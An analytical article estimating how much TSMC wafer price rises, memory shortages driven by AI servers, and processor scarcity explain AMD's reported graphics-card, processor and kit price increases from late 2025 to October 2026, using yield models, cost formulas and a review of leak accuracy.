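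The RX 9070 XT has a single 356.5 mm² die, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 Series Technical Deep Dive*. TSMC makes it on N4C, one of its 4 nm processes. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², enough for 198 such dies before the edge correction, which removes 35 and leaves 163. At an illustrative $20,000 a wafer, AMD pays about $123 for each die, and a 10% rise adds $12.

The formula slightly overstates the count because it ignores the unusable rim of the wafer and the gaps left between dies for the saw. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the parts used in AI chips, allows for a 3 mm rim. Using the same rim here would reduce the count to 156 and raise the cost per die by about 5%.

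### How many of them work?

Some of the 163 dies will have defects. The simplest yield model, which IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* calls the Poisson model, is:

Y = exp(−D·S)

Y is the share of dies that work, and D is the defect density, the average number of defects per unit of area. The model assumes that defects land at random and that any defect ruins a die. A die of area S then has D·S defects on average, and the probability that it has none is exp(−D·S).

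At 0.1 defects per cm², a 3.57 cm² die averages 0.357 defects, and 70% of dies have none. That leaves 114 good dies per wafer at about $175 each, so a 10% rise in the wafer price adds about $17.50 to the cost of each good die.

Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies defect-free than the Poisson model predicts. The textbook exercise *IMD1 Integrated Circuit Cost* uses a different formula, Y = 1/(1 + D·S/2)², which gives a yield of 72% and a cost increase of $17. The choice of model therefore makes little difference for a die of this size.

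The defect density matters more, and 0.1 defects per cm² is only an assumption. Nvidia's B200, an AI accelerator with two dies of about 800 mm² each, provides a check because TSMC also makes it on a 4 nm process. Epoch AI assumes that 40–70% of those dies work, most likely 60%. In the Poisson model, a 60% yield on a die that large implies about 0.064 defects per cm², and the full range implies 0.045–0.115. At those densities, 66–85% of RX 9070 XT dies would work, most likely about 80%. At 80%, the 10% rise would add about $15 per good die instead of $17.50. The yield estimate is for a different company's chip, but it suggests that 0.1 is slightly pessimistic.

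AMD can also sell some of the dies that fail. The cheaper RX 9070 uses the same silicon with part of it switched off, so it can use a die whose defect is in a part that can be disabled. This spreads the cost of the wafer over more cards and lowers the increase per card a little further.

### What does TSMC charge for a wafer?

The best recent estimate of the price of a 4 nm wafer is Epoch AI's, which ranges from $16,000 to $20,000 with a median of $18,500. Epoch AI puts a 5 nm wafer at $17,500 and a 3 nm wafer at $20,000. It uses these prices and the revenue TSMC reports for each node to work out how many wafers TSMC shipped in 2024 and 2025.

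Two other estimates are close to this. For the B200, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's version of the 4 nm process at $17,000 a wafer. The chip cost model *CATCH* (2025) uses $0.25 per mm² at 5 nm, or about $17,700 a wafer.

Epoch AI's prices may be a little low. The research firm SemiAnalysis separately estimated how many 3 nm wafers TSMC shipped in each quarter of 2025. Dividing TSMC's 3 nm revenue by those estimates gives an average price of $20,800–22,700, or 4–13% more than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price could explain the difference. The comparison covers only 3 nm, so it is harder to tell whether Epoch AI's 4 nm price is also low.

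None of these estimates is for late 2026. TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC would raise its prices for 3 nm to 7 nm wafers by single-digit percentages in 2026. An 8% increase would raise Epoch AI's median for 4 nm to $20,000, the round figure used here. That makes it a reasonable guess at what AMD was paying before the next increase, due in January 2027. It may be too high, because AMD is a large customer and may get a discount.

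Articles about AMD's prices still cite outdated wafer prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* put a 4 nm or 5 nm wafer at about $15,000. The bank Morgan Stanley, in a note described in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #price hike*, expected a 10% increase in 2025 to take 4 nm wafers from $18,000 to about $20,000, which for some customers would have been 25% more than in early 2021. The gap between $15,000 and $18,000 is larger than the increase that AMD was supposedly passing on. Part of the gap may be real, because TSMC's prices vary by customer.

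The table shows how much a 10% rise in the wafer price adds to the cost of each good RX 9070 XT die, for a range of starting wafer prices and defect densities.

| Wafer price before the rise | 0.05 defects per cm² (84% yield) | 0.1 defects per cm² (70% yield) | 0.2 defects per cm² (49% yield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $12 | $14 | $20 |
| $18,500 | $14 | $16 | $23 |
| $20,000 | $15 | $18 | $25 |

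The values in the right-hand column are unlikely for a process as well established as TSMC's 4 nm. The increase in the other two columns is $12 to $18, or 2–3% of the card's $599 recommended price. A 10% rise in that price would be about $60.

### Ryzen processors

A desktop Ryzen 9000 processor contains at least two dies. The compute die has eight cores and measures 70.6 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Zen 5 chips pack in 8.315 billion transistors per compute die*. TSMC makes it on a 4 nm process too. The formula gives 922 dies per wafer, and at 0.1 defects per cm², 93% of them work. At $20,000 a wafer, each good die costs $23, and a 10% rise adds $2.30.

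The RX 9070 XT's die is five times as large but costs more than seven times as much. Large dies waste more of the wafer's edge and are more likely to contain a defect. Splitting a processor into several small dies avoids some of this loss and also reduces the dollar amount that a wafer price increase adds to its cost.

The second die, the I/O die, connects the cores to memory and other devices. It measures 122 mm² and uses an older 6 nm process, according to TechPowerUp (2024). *CATCH* gives no price for 6 nm, so this estimate uses its 7 nm price of $0.13 per mm², or about $9,200 a wafer, because 6 nm is a refinement of 7 nm. At that price, each good I/O die costs about $20, and a 10% rise adds $2. If TSMC raises both wafer prices by the same percentage, the I/O die contributes almost as much to the increase as the newer die, because it is larger.

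Higher wafer prices add $4.30 to the combined cost of the two dies in an eight-core Ryzen. A 16-core model has a second compute die, which raises the added cost to about $6.60. If AMD sold the eight-core chip to distributors for a hypothetical $200, a 10% price rise would bring in another $20 per chip, more than four times the added wafer cost.

Moving to a new process can cost AMD far more than a 10% rise on the old one. Wccftech relays a leak that AMD's next-generation compute die will measure about 76 mm² and use TSMC's 2 nm process. TrendForce puts the price of a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000. At that price and 0.1 defects per cm², each good die would cost about $38, or $15 more than the current one, though it would have 12 cores instead of eight. New processes usually have more defects at first, so the real difference could be larger. TrendForce relays a similar estimate for Apple, in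 which the move to 2 nm and TSMC's price increases could together add $10–20 to the cost of each processor.

### Packaging, memory and AI accelerators

AMD's packaging, testing and memory costs don't automatically rise when wafer prices do, so the effect of a wafer price increase depends on how much of a product's cost is silicon.

The main cost besides silicon in an RX 9070 XT kit is 16 GB of GDDR6. If that memory cost AMD as much as the silicon, wafers would be slightly less than half of the kit's cost once packaging is included, and a 10% wafer increase would add less than 5% to it. A boxed Ryzen has no memory, so silicon is a larger share of its cost. If packaging and testing cost $10 for an eight-core chip, wafers would be about 80% of the total, and the same increase would add about 8%. Both examples are hypothetical because AMD does not publish the cost of individual products.

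AI accelerators are at the other extreme. Epoch AI estimated that memory made up 63% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on accelerator components at the end of 2025, packaging 15% and other parts 9%. It put the share for the dies that do the computing at around 13–14% throughout 2024 and 2025. A 10% increase in wafer prices would therefore add about 1.4% to the component cost of a typical accelerator.

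Nvidia's B200, for example, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Only $900 of that is for the dies, while memory costs $2,900 and packaging $1,100. Roughly another $1,000 goes on dies and memory that Nvidia scraps when packaging fails. A 10% wafer price increase adds $90 to the cost of the dies and about $24 to the cost of the scrapped ones, for a total of $114, or 1.8% of the production cost.

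TSMC also packages nearly all leading accelerators. If it raised packaging prices by 10% too, that would add $110 to the cost of a B200 and bring the total increase to about 3.5%. But in November 2026 TechSpot reported that packaging and testing prices had not yet risen further, although chip designers thought they might.

### Two ways of passing the cost on

How much AMD needs to raise prices to cover a more expensive wafer depends on whether it wants to keep its profit per chip the same in dollars or its gross margin the same as a percentage. Keeping the margin the same takes a much larger price rise.

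Let m be the gross margin, w the wafer's share of the cost of the product, and t the percentage by which the wafer price rises. If the price is P, the cost is (1 − m)P, and the dearer wafer adds w·t·(1 − m)P to it. To keep the same profit in dollars, AMD has to raise its price by exactly that amount, a rise of:

w·t·(1 − m)

To keep the same percentage margin, the price has to grow in proportion to the total cost. That cost has gone up by w·t, so the price must rise by:

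w·t

Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $44 to make, a margin of 56%, close to AMD's company-wide margin. Suppose also that half the cost, $22, is for wafers. A 10% wafer price increase then adds $2.20 to the cost. If AMD charges $102.20, it still earns $56 per chip, but its margin falls to 54.8%. To get back to 56%, it has to charge $105, which raises its profit to $58.80 per chip. The table gives both increases for other cases, with the margin held at 56%.

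| Wafer share of cost | Wafer price rise | Price rise that keeps profit in dollars | Price rise that keeps the percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 14% (typical AI accelerator) | 10% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The 25% case is the maximum in Shilov's account, which applies only to some wafers ordered beyond a customer's original commitment.

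A figure from the Taiwanese chip industry gives a rough check on the first formula. If a company doesn't raise its price, its margin falls by w·t·(1 − m). TechSpot reported that wafer increases of 10% to more than 20% would cut Taiwanese designers' gross margins by 4–5 percentage points if they couldn't pass the increases on. For a designer with a 50% margin that spends 60% of its costs on wafers, the formula gives a similar loss of 4.5 points from a 15% increase.

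Companies have reason to prefer the second method because investors watch the percentage margin closely, and because a company that protects only its profit per chip will earn less in total if the higher price deters some buyers. Competition makes this harder, since a rival that accepts a lower margin can undercut the price. When chips are scarce, AMD can charge what buyers will pay, whatever the wafer costs.

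### What a uniform 10% rise would mean

A 10% wafer increase leads to a 10% price rise in only one row of the table, where wafers are AMD's entire cost and AMD keeps its percentage margin unchanged. Wallstreetcn's claim that AMD was making a "full pass-through" is correct only under those two assumptions. No AMD product meets the first, because every chip also has packaging and testing costs.

Wafer costs also don't explain the list of products in ChannelGate's report well. If AMD were passing on higher wafer prices product by product, accelerators should have had the smallest percentage increase and Ryzen, which ChannelGate left out, one of the largest. Even a 25% rise in wafer prices would justify raising the price of a typical accelerator by only 3.5% if AMD wanted to keep its percentage margin. AMD may have chosen a round number because a flat percentage is easier to announce than a separate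 figure for each model, but that would still be a company-wide pricing decision that wafer costs alone don't explain.

If AMD raised the price of the $100 chip to $110 and only wafers had become more expensive, its profit per chip would grow by 14%, from $56 to $63.80, and its margin would rise to 58%. This assumes that buyers accepted the higher price.

Other costs were also rising, however, which changes this result. At a price of $110, AMD's margin stays at 56% if the remaining $22 of costs also rises by 10%, and its profit stays at $56 if those costs rise by 35%. The memory shortage makes such increases plausible for graphics kits and accelerators. For chipsets, packaging costs or a wider margin would have to account for the rest of a 10% price rise.

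The 56% margin is an average over products that probably differ a great deal. If graphics cards have a lower margin than AMD's data-centre chips, AMD needs a larger percentage price rise on them to protect its profit in dollars. If wafers make up half the cost of a product, that rise is 3.5% at a 30% margin, compared with 2.2% at 56%. Keeping the percentage margin unchanged requires a 5% rise in both cases, because w·t does not depend on the margin. A lower margin on graphics cards would therefore narrow the gap between the two methods, but neither would give a rise of 10%.

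## Why had AMD's prices already been rising for a year?

In November 2025, ten months before ChannelGate's post about wafers, AMD reportedly told its partners that graphics cards would cost more. Memory then became several times more expensive, and in 2026 processors also became scarce. AI data centres caused both problems by buying huge amounts of memory and large numbers of server processors.

### How AI servers made memory expensive

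Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned about 90% of the world's DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). They make HBM for AI accelerators on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM (S&P Global, 2026). HBM is very profitable, so when AI companies order more of it, the memory makers switch lines to HBM and make less memory for PCs, phones and graphics cards.

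AI also raised demand for conventional DRAM (every kind except HBM). As AI companies moved from training models to running them for users, cloud companies began to order more general-purpose servers, which use conventional DRAM modules. Memory makers gave these orders priority too, because server memory earns them more than PC and phone memory. TrendForce reports that HBM contract prices were falling in early 2026, while conventional DRAM prices almost doubled in one quarter.

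In January 2026, American and Chinese cloud companies and server makers were competing for annual memory supply agreements, and even large PC makers with guaranteed allocations were running down their stocks, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). The cloud companies accepted higher prices, and other customers had to follow to get any supply. Makers of PCs and graphics cards can hardly outbid the biggest cloud companies. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage would take up 47% of those companies' capital spending for the year.

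The memory makers could not increase production quickly because new cleanrooms take a long time to build. In 2026 they were relying mainly on newer processes to get more memory out of their existing factories. Analysts cited by The Next Web did not expect much relief until new factories opened in late 2027 or 2028.

Large buyers usually pay a contract price, which they agree with a memory maker for a quarter or longer. The spot price is what buyers pay for immediate delivery. The table below links TrendForce's quarterly contract price figures into one series. The first figure comes from Evertiq (2026) and the last from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The forecasts for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and *AI Server Demand Continues to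 Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

| Quarter | Rise in conventional DRAM contract prices | Price level (third quarter of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | 145–150 |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | 280–297 |
| Q2 2026 (forecast) | 58–63% | 442–484 |
| Q3 2026 (forecast) | 13–18% | 500–571 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 10–15% | 550–657 |

On these figures, conventional DRAM cost 5 to 5.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. As a rough check, DRAM revenue grew by 369% over the same year while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint research cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so revenue per unit shipped was about 4.5 times as high. Counterpoint's total appears to cover all DRAM, including HBM, whose contract prices fell early in 2026, so this figure should be somewhat lower.

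Most of the increase came before July. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but by only 5–10% in the first quarter and 0–5% in each of the last two quarters.

Memory prices affect the cost of AI accelerators much more than wafer prices do. By Epoch AI's estimate of component costs, a 10% rise in the price of HBM adds about 6% to the cost of a typical accelerator, compared with 1.4% for the same rise in wafer prices. ChannelGate's September report attributed the planned increase in accelerator prices to TSMC, but HBM would explain it better if HBM prices were rising. They probably were, because Evertiq cites a forecast that average DRAM prices including HBM would rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter, faster than those of conventional DRAM alone. Part of that difference could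 instead come from HBM making up a larger share of the total.

### From memory to graphics cards

The price of GDDR6, the memory used in all of AMD's current graphics cards, rose despite weak demand because memory makers had moved capacity to other products. In July 2026, TrendForce described demand for graphics memory as weak, partly because notebook sales had fallen. By October, suppliers were cutting GDDR6 production and gradually leaving the market, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Meanwhile, some PC brands were considering a return to GDDR6 to save money on parts.

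The spot price of GDDR6 rose from about $2.50 per gigabyte in autumn 2025 to $7.50 by July 2026, according to a MyDrivers (Kuai Keji) report cited by TrendForce. At those spot prices, the 16 GB of memory on an RX 9070 XT went from $40 to $120. The extra $80 is about five times the $15–18 that a 10% wafer price increase would add to the cost of the card's chip. AMD probably buys most of its memory on contract, so its own costs may have risen by less, or later.

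Higher memory prices can easily account for a 10% increase in the price of a kit. If AMD charged a board partner a hypothetical $400 for the RX 9070 XT kit, a 10% increase would be $40, half the rise in the spot price of the kit's memory.

MyDrivers reports that AMD kept graphics card prices fairly stable through 2025 because it had agreed memory prices in advance, and that these agreements ran out in 2026. AMD then had to pay closer to the current price for memory, and it could pass the extra cost on to board partners in the price of the kit.

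However, the contracts cannot have protected AMD completely, because it started raising prices before 2026. In November 2025, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that AMD had told partners to expect an increase of at least 10% because of memory costs. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to allegedly raise graphics card prices by at least 10%*, this was reportedly AMD's second increase in a few months, but it had absorbed the first one itself. AMD has not published the contracts' terms, but they may have covered only some of the memory, or AMD may have raised its prices before the contracts expired.

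The early increases looked like a charge for memory. Overclock3D's *AMD reportedly raises GPU prices for partners* translates a ChannelGate post reporting a first increase of $20 for cards with 8 GB and $40 for cards with 16 GB. The distributor who spoke to Tom's Hardware in December gave half those amounts, also based only on the quantity of memory. The increase reported in the summer of 2026 was a percentage of the whole kit. The RX 9070 XT and the 16 GB RX 9060 XT have the same amount of memory, but a flat 10% raises the RX 9070 XT's price more because its GPU costs more. So AMD was either charging more for the silicon as well or using a simple percentage that only roughly matched its memory costs.

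### Did kit prices rise in both July and August?

The July and August reports describe a single increase. In June, Wccftech's *AMD Reportedly Plots Another 10-15% RX 9000 Price Hike* reported that AMD expected graphics memory to become more expensive in the second half of the year and might raise prices by 10–15% from July. On 1 July, *AMD Tells ASUS, XFX, And Sapphire To Brace For 10% Costlier Radeon* (Khan, 2026) reported that AMD had notified board partners of a 10% increase that month. At the end of July, ChannelGate reported another notice, for an increase of at least 10% from August. Two separate 10% increases would have made kits 21% more expensive.

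But AMD had postponed the July increase. TweakTown's *AMD Radeon GPU prices set to increase by 10% in August* links the August notice to the plan AMD had settled on a month earlier but not carried out. It also calls the August increase a "fresh round", so readers could easily count the same increase twice.

Graphics cards in China became much more expensive in July. *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (Mujtaba, 2026), published on 26 July, attributed the increase to the cost of graphics memory. The increase doesn't show that AMD had already raised its kit prices, because shops were stockpiling cards in expectation of further increases, and Nvidia's cards were affected too.

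All the accounts of the delay come from ChannelGate, so they don't independently confirm one another. They are still fairly credible, because ChannelGate's sources had little to gain by saying AMD had postponed an increase.

### Why processors became more expensive

Outlook Respawn's *AMD CPU Prices Rise Up to 15% Amid AI-Driven Supply Crunch* (2026) lists the DRAM shortage among the reasons AMD raised processor prices in the spring of 2026, although Ryzen processors contain no DRAM. Expensive memory should have pushed desktop processor prices down, because it discourages people from buying PCs. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Desktop CPU shipments crater 20% amid high component costs* reported a 20% fall in shipments, so desktop buyers were not driving prices up.

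The demand came from servers. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, run largely on general-purpose servers with x86 processors, the type AMD and Intel make. TrendForce explains that these servers are good at handling many tasks at once. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were therefore buying ordinary processors alongside their AI accelerators.

Delivery times grew quickly. In early February 2026, a Reuters report carried by RTÉ put the wait for some AMD products in China at eight to ten weeks, and for some Intel server processors at up to six months. Around the end of March, an executive at a server manufacturer told Nikkei Asia that the average wait for processors in general, not only AMD's, had grown from one or two weeks to between eight and twelve. Another executive, at a gaming PC brand, worried that "even if we pay more, we still cannot get more".

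AMD had less control over its supply than Intel. TechSpot points out that Intel's own factories partly protect it, while AMD has to compete with other chip designers for foundry capacity. AMD also has to decide which products to make with the wafers it gets. heise online's *Processor shortage to become acute in the coming months* reports that AMD and Intel were concentrating on server processors, which left fewer chips for desktops and laptops. A wafer shortage can therefore raise processor prices even if TSMC's price per wafer stays the same.

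The shortage affected some process nodes more than others. Willetts reports in *Intel and AMD CPU prices are increasing by up to 20%* that Taiwan's Commercial Times focused on TSMC's 3 nm process. TSMC had kept adding 3 nm capacity to meet demand for processors and AI chips, though it would normally have stopped expanding a process that old. Current desktop Ryzen processors use 4 nm and 6 nm dies, so a 3 nm shortage affects them less directly.

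In the spring, Nikkei Asia reported that AMD was preparing to raise processor prices by up to 15%. The Commercial Times reported that, across AMD and Intel, prices rose between March and June by 5–10% for consumer processors and 10–20% for server processors. The larger increase for server chips fits the shortage, since demand was strongest for servers. The Commercial Times also expected AMD to raise prices by another 16–17% later in the year.

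Willetts thought these increases had not yet reached shops, but the evidence was mixed. The Ryzen 7 9800X3D, a popular gaming processor, was within a few dollars of its record price in the United States but at its lowest price ever in Britain.

AMD had also raised processor prices once before the shortage became widely known. On 1 December 2025, it started charging distributors more for Ryzen 9000 and older models, according to Notebookcheck's *AMD quietly raises CPU prices*. Overclock3D confirmed the increase in a separate article from its report on graphics cards. AMD gave no reason, and the amount varied by model. The change came right after the Black Friday sales, so part of it may have been the end of discounts.

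The processor shortage had begun to ease by the second half of 2026, which made memory harder to get. A server needs both, so as more processors became available, cloud companies and server makers ordered more memory. 蘇 gives this as a reason server DRAM was still in short supply in the fourth quarter.

### AMD's reported increases, November 2025 to August 2026

The table lists the reports by date. The first ChannelGate report comes from Mujtaba, in *AMD Reportedly Notifies of Imminent GPU Price Hike*.

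| Reported | Product | Size | Stated cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | Graphics cards | Not given | Memory | ChannelGate, via Mujtaba |
| 24 November 2025 | Graphics cards | At least 10% | Memory | UDN, via Tom's Hardware |
| 1–2 December 2025 | Ryzen 9000 and older processors | Varies by model | None given | Overclock3D, Notebookcheck |
| Around early December 2025 | Graphics cards | $20 for 8 GB, $40 for 16 GB | Memory | ChannelGate, via Overclock3D |
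| December 2025 | GPU-and-memory kits | $10 for every 8 GB | Memory | Distributor quoted by Tom's Hardware |
| March–April 2026 | Processors | Up to 15% | Server demand and shortages | Nikkei Asia, via Outlook Respawn |
| June 2026 | Processors (AMD and Intel) | 5–10% for consumer and 10–20% for server models since March | AI demand and limited capacity | Commercial Times, via Willetts |
| June 2026 | Radeon RX 9000 cards | 10–15%, planned | Memory | ChannelGate, via Wccftech |
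| 1 July 2026 | GPU-and-memory kits | About 10%, from July | Memory | ChannelGate, via Khan |
| End of July 2026 | GPU-and-memory kits | At least 10%, from August | Memory | ChannelGate, via TweakTown |

The table lists more reports than there were price increases. The four reports about graphics cards and kits in November and December 2025 probably describe one increase, and the three from June and July 2026 describe another. The two processor reports from spring and June 2026 also overlap. News sites counted the increases differently. Khan thought the July notice might be the third Radeon increase reported in 2026, while MyDrivers called it AMD's second in six months.

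### How accurate were ChannelGate's earlier reports?

ChannelGate was right that graphics card prices would go up, but less reliable about when and by how much.

| ChannelGate's report | Did a second source confirm it? | What happened to prices? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025: graphics cards will cost more | Yes, UDN and later a distributor | They rose in American shops, but not until after December |
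| December 2025: $20 for 8 GB, $40 for 16 GB | Partly; the distributor gave half the amount | Shop prices eventually rose by more than either figure |
| June 2026: 10–15% in the third quarter | No | AMD reportedly set the increase at 10% or more |
| 1 July 2026: about 10% in July | No | AMD reportedly postponed it |
| End of July 2026: at least 10% from August | No | AMD's guide prices in China were higher, but ChannelGate is the source for those too |

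UDN's article appeared about a week after ChannelGate's first report, so UDN could have been following up the same rumour. The distributor's account is better confirmation because it described an increase that AMD had already made. ChannelGate's post also mentioned card brands notifying their own distributors, so the amounts may differ because $20 and $40 were what the brands planned to add, including AMD's smaller increase. PC Gamer's *AMD graphics card prices could rise by $40* cited the same figure of $20 per 8 GB from harukaze5719, who later relayed the September report and may have got the figure from ChannelGate.

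In American shops, the cheapest RX 9070 XT cost $599 in late November 2025 and $689 on 1 August 2026, a rise of 15%, partly because a Black Friday offer had ended. The Next Web reported that the RX 9060 XT was selling for $400 to $550 at about the same time, well above its recommended prices. These increases came before cards built from the more expensive August kits could have reached the shops.

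The RX 9070 XT's $90 increase was also much larger than the $20 that the distributor reported for its kit. Board partners and shops must have raised their own prices too, or AMD made other increases that nobody reported. ChannelGate had forecast in December that 16 GB cards would cost about 600 yuan (roughly $85) more in China by the end of 2026. The RX 9070 XT's American price had risen by about that much by August.

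The reports of June and July 2026 are harder to assess. Khan traces the first two to the ChannelGate forum, and coverage of the August notice relies on it too. AMD had not publicly acknowledged the increase in that notice when TweakTown reported it.

ChannelGate's record makes the September report of an increase on graphics chips believable, but gives reason to doubt that the increase would start on time. All five earlier reports were about graphics cards, so they don't show how much ChannelGate knows about chipsets, accelerators or TSMC's prices. Other outlets broke the news of AMD's processor increases in December 2025 and spring 2026, so ChannelGate's failure to mention Ryzen in September is even weaker evidence that AMD had no processor increase planned.

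## Did AMD's prices rise after September?

AMD's recommended prices for Radeon graphics cards in China rose in October 2026, as did shop prices in other countries. ChannelGate had predicted an increase in the fourth quarter, so it was right about the direction and the quarter for graphics cards. Its prediction also covered motherboard chipsets and AI accelerators, but follow-up reports in October and early November gave no prices for either.

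### AMD's prices in October

AMD adjusted the prices it charges board partners on 1 October, the first day of the quarter, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhatnak az AMD videókártyák novembertől* (2026), which doesn't give the size of the change. IT之家 and 吕 also mention an October increase without a figure. Both rely on ChannelGate or its parent group, so the same source predicted the increase and later reported that it had happened.

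Around 12 October, Board Channels published AMD's new recommended retail prices for several cards. Olšan, in *Grafické karty Radeon co nevidět zdraží, AMD globálně zvedlo ceny*, reports that AMD had already informed its partners and that the increase applied worldwide. But SecurityDog (2026), in *AMD soll Radeon-Preise für das vierte Quartal anheben*, notes that the published amounts were for China and that AMD had not confirmed any change elsewhere.

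| Card | Memory | Old price (yuan) | New price (yuan) | Increase (yuan) | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | 6,999 | 6,999 | 0 | 0 |
| RX 9070 | 16 GB | 5,599 | 6,299 | 700 | 12.5 |
| RX 9060 XT 16 GB | 16 GB | 4,299 | 4,899 | 600 | 14.0 |
| RX 9070 GRE | 12 GB | 4,599 | 4,999 | 400 | 8.7 |
| RX 9060 XT 8 GB | 8 GB | 3,099 | 3,399 | 300 | 9.7 |
| RX 7650 GRE | 8 GB | 2,599 | 2,999 | 400 | 15.4 |

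Olšan gives the new price of the 8 GB RX 9060 XT as 3,390 yuan, probably a misprint for 3,399, since all the other prices end in 99. The old prices in the table are the new ones minus the reported increases.

The average increase for the six cards is 10%, but its match with the reported figure is partly luck. Without the RX 7650 GRE, an older model, the average is 9%, and neither average is weighted by sales volume. The individual increases are far from the uniform 10% in ChannelGate's September report.

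These are also prices for finished cards, whereas ChannelGate described what AMD charges for chips. If the kit is half the cost of a card, its price would have to rise 25% to make an RX 9070 12.5% more expensive. Either AMD raised its kit prices by much more than 10%, or the new recommended prices also cover other costs, earlier increases or wider margins.

### Why did the RX 9070 XT stay the same?

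Olšan was puzzled that the top card's price hadn't changed, and wondered whether the leaked figure was wrong or AMD would raise the price later. But *AMD podnosi ceny Radeonów RX 9000* (Wedelek, 2026) reports that AMD had already raised this card's price in China in August, from 5,599 to 6,999 yuan, the largest increase of that round. Wedelek puts the increase at about 20%, apparently by dividing it by the new price, but it was 25% of the old price.

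AMD may have left the RX 9070 XT's price unchanged in October because it had already risen 40% since launch. In August, 吕 listed launch prices of 4,999 yuan for the XT and 4,499 for the RX 9070. The October change brought the RX 9070 to 40% above its launch price too, so AMD seems to have raised both cards by the same percentage overall but on different schedules. This restored the original gap, with the XT costing 11% more, although Olšan thought the XT had become an unusually good buy next to the RX 9070.

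The other cards don't fit this pattern. The 16 GB RX 9060 XT is now 69% above its launch price, while the RX 9070 GRE is only 19% above, so AMD did not raise prices by the same percentage across the whole range.

### Do the increases follow wafers or memory?

The two versions of the RX 9060 XT have the same GPU and differ mainly in memory, so a more expensive wafer would add the same amount to the cost of each. But in October, the price of the 8 GB version rose by 300 yuan and that of the 16 GB version by 600, in proportion to their memory.

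The other cards in the current generation, apart from the RX 9070 XT, follow roughly the same rule. The RX 9070 GRE went up by 33 yuan per gigabyte, both versions of the RX 9060 XT by 37.5 and the RX 9070 by 44. AMD rounds its recommended prices to the nearest hundred yuan or so, so small differences are meaningless. AMD seems to have set the increases mainly by the amount of memory, as it reportedly did with its first kit increases in late 2025.

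However, recent memory price rises do not fully explain the increases in recommended prices. ChannelGate later reported that GDDR6 became 8–10% more expensive in the third quarter. At the July spot price of $7.50 per gigabyte, that adds $0.60–0.75 per gigabyte, or 4–5 yuan at the exchange rate implied by Wedelek's figures (6.75 yuan to the dollar). The recommended prices rose by about eight times as much per gigabyte.

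The third-quarter rise in memory prices and a 10% wafer price increase together account for about a quarter of the RX 9070's 700 yuan ($104) increase. The memory rise comes to $10–12 per card, and the wafer increase would add $15–18. AMD may have been recovering part of the much larger memory increases earlier in the year, and Olšan also mentions higher costs for other components, assembly, packaging and shipping. Some of the increase may have been extra margin for AMD, its partners or the shops.

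### What shops charged

The best evidence from shops is a price survey by Hardware Unboxed, a YouTube channel that tests PC hardware. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) presents the survey in writing. The survey covered ten countries: the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, India, the Philippines and Australia. It compared October 2026 prices with September's, and with February's to show the change over the year.

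For each card and country, the testers used price comparison sites to find the cheapest model, then checked that the shop had it in stock at that price. The survey covers Nvidia's GeForce cards from the RTX 5050 to the RTX 5090, two Intel Arc models and five Radeon cards: both versions of the RX 9060 XT, the RX 9070 GRE, the RX 9070 and the RX 9070 XT.

Prices across all three brands rose by an average of about 35% in three months. InternetUA's *AMD готує нове підвищення цін на Radeon через подорожчання пам’яті* (2026) gives October increases of 17% for the 16 GB RX 9060 XT and 12% for the RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT.

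These figures confirm, independently of ChannelGate, that Radeon cards became more expensive. But the 12% increase for the RX 9070 cards was close to the whole market's recent average of 10.5% a month (35% over three months). GeForce cards had taken "the biggest hit" in the previous round of price rises, according to TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026), but Radeon cards were catching up by October.

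Shop prices for the RX 9070 and the RX 9070 XT also both rose by 12%, although AMD's new list raised the recommended price of only the RX 9070. If recommended prices had been driving shop prices, the XT should have risen less, which suggests that shops were responding to something besides the new list. The comparison is imperfect because the list was for China, which the survey does not cover, and because AMD may have raised the kit price of both cards on 1 October.

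Most Radeon cards in Germany were also priced below the new recommended level, though they had long been above their original recommended prices. The new Chinese price of an RX 9070 is about €837 at the exchange rate Olšan uses. SecurityDog, citing the magazine PC Games Hardware, reports German shop prices of roughly €670 to €761 for the card, 9–20% less.

Hardware Unboxed's method also makes its monthly figures volatile. If three shops charge $600, $640 and $650 for a card and the cheapest sells out, the lowest price rises by almost 7% although no shop has changed its price. The cheapest RTX 5050 in the United States rose 35% in a month, from $310 to $420, while prices in most other countries rose only slightly. Averaging ten countries smooths out some of these jumps.

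### Why shop prices outran AMD's, or lagged behind

Board partners need time to build and ship cards, so most cards on sale in October were probably made from kits bought in September or earlier, including kits AMD had repriced in August. Part of the October rise in shop prices may therefore have come from the August increase. 3DM had written in July that a kit price increase passes gradually through agents and distributors.

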